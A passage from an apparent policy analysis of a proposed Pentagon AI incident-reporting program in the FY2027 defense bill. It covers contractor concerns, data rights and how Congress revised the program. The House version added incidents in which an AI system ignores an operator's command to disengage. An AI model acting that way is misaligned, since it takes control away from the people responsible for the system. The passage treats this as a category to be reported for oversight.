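The 300 labeling errors in the drone test show why this complaint is fair. If 20 programs ran similar tests and reported every error separately, the official would receive 6,000 reports. A staff that could examine ten a day would need 600 working days, so a serious warning could wait a long time for review. But a narrow definition that covered only incidents that caused harm would exclude near misses, which offer a chance to learn before anyone is hurt. A better rule might require immediate reports of errors that could kill someone and a monthly summary of the rest.

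Wiley Rein also warned that contractors might get less protection than they hope, because the draft rules out only punishment based on a report "alone." A Pentagon buyer who learns from a company's report that its model fails in rain has a good reason to prefer another model. Forbidding the buyer to use that information would be dangerous, but letting the buyer use it gives the company a motive to hide faults. The Pentagon could reduce this motive by treating hidden faults as much worse than reported ones.

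Finally, the firm worries that companies may hesitate to show the Pentagon unfinished models if every weakness goes on record. That could make systems less safe, because crews could comment only once changes were expensive, as Jeffrey Ding found with earlier military software. Lighter reporting rules for early prototypes would help, provided the full rules took effect before anyone relied on the system.

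Companies also want to protect their technical data. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) opposes provisions in the House and Senate bills that would presume broad government rights to use whatever contractors deliver. The Chamber argues that the Pentagon can already negotiate for additional rights when it needs them.

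If a defense department negotiates access to a vendor's logs only after a failure, investigators could have to wait. The original contract could instead let investigators see specified records for safety purposes and forbid them to pass those records to the vendor's competitors. This would give investigators much of what they need without giving the government general rights to the model.

### What Congress did with the proposal

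The House committee kept the incident program when it reported the full defense bill on June 15, 2026. The program became section 1502, according to the text in Bill Sponsor's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The committee also expanded the definition of an incident to six parts by adding a system that ignores an operator's command to disengage and one that behaves in a way that "raises concerns regarding system control and autonomy." The first addition is clear enough to apply, but the second could cover almost anything, which strengthens the complaint about broad definitions.

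The program's purpose now included finding risks that arise when people and machines work together. But its definition of an incident still covered only what the AI system did, so a crew's misunderstanding of a system that was working correctly could go unreported.

The committee also required more detail when an AI incident kills or injures a member of the armed forces. The annual report would have to describe the event, its cause and the corrective action, so lawmakers could check a year later whether the Pentagon had done what it promised. The requirement leaves out civilians and allied troops, so it would not cover a repeat of the *Vincennes* shootdown or the loss of another British Tornado.

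The House amended the bill on the floor before passing it in July, so the text it passed may differ from the committee's. The Senate Armed Services Committee considered its own version in closed session and reported it on June 15, according to the Congressional Research Service. PRIA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, an automated summary of the Senate committee's version, describes new plans and officials for AI risks but mentions no incident-reporting program. The bill is very long, so the summary could easily have missed one.

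The House and Senate were still reconciling their versions on October 6, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent its letter. On October 15, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's bill with the Senate committee's. Neither version binds the Pentagon unless it becomes law.

Unlike the House program, the Senate committee's bill would require contractors that use AI to give the Pentagon a machine-readable list of their AI components before winning a contract and update it within 48 hours of a change, according to PRIA. If the lists named base models and their versions, an official could search them for every program affected by the ambulance error. For special access programs, the official would also need permission to search the secret lists.
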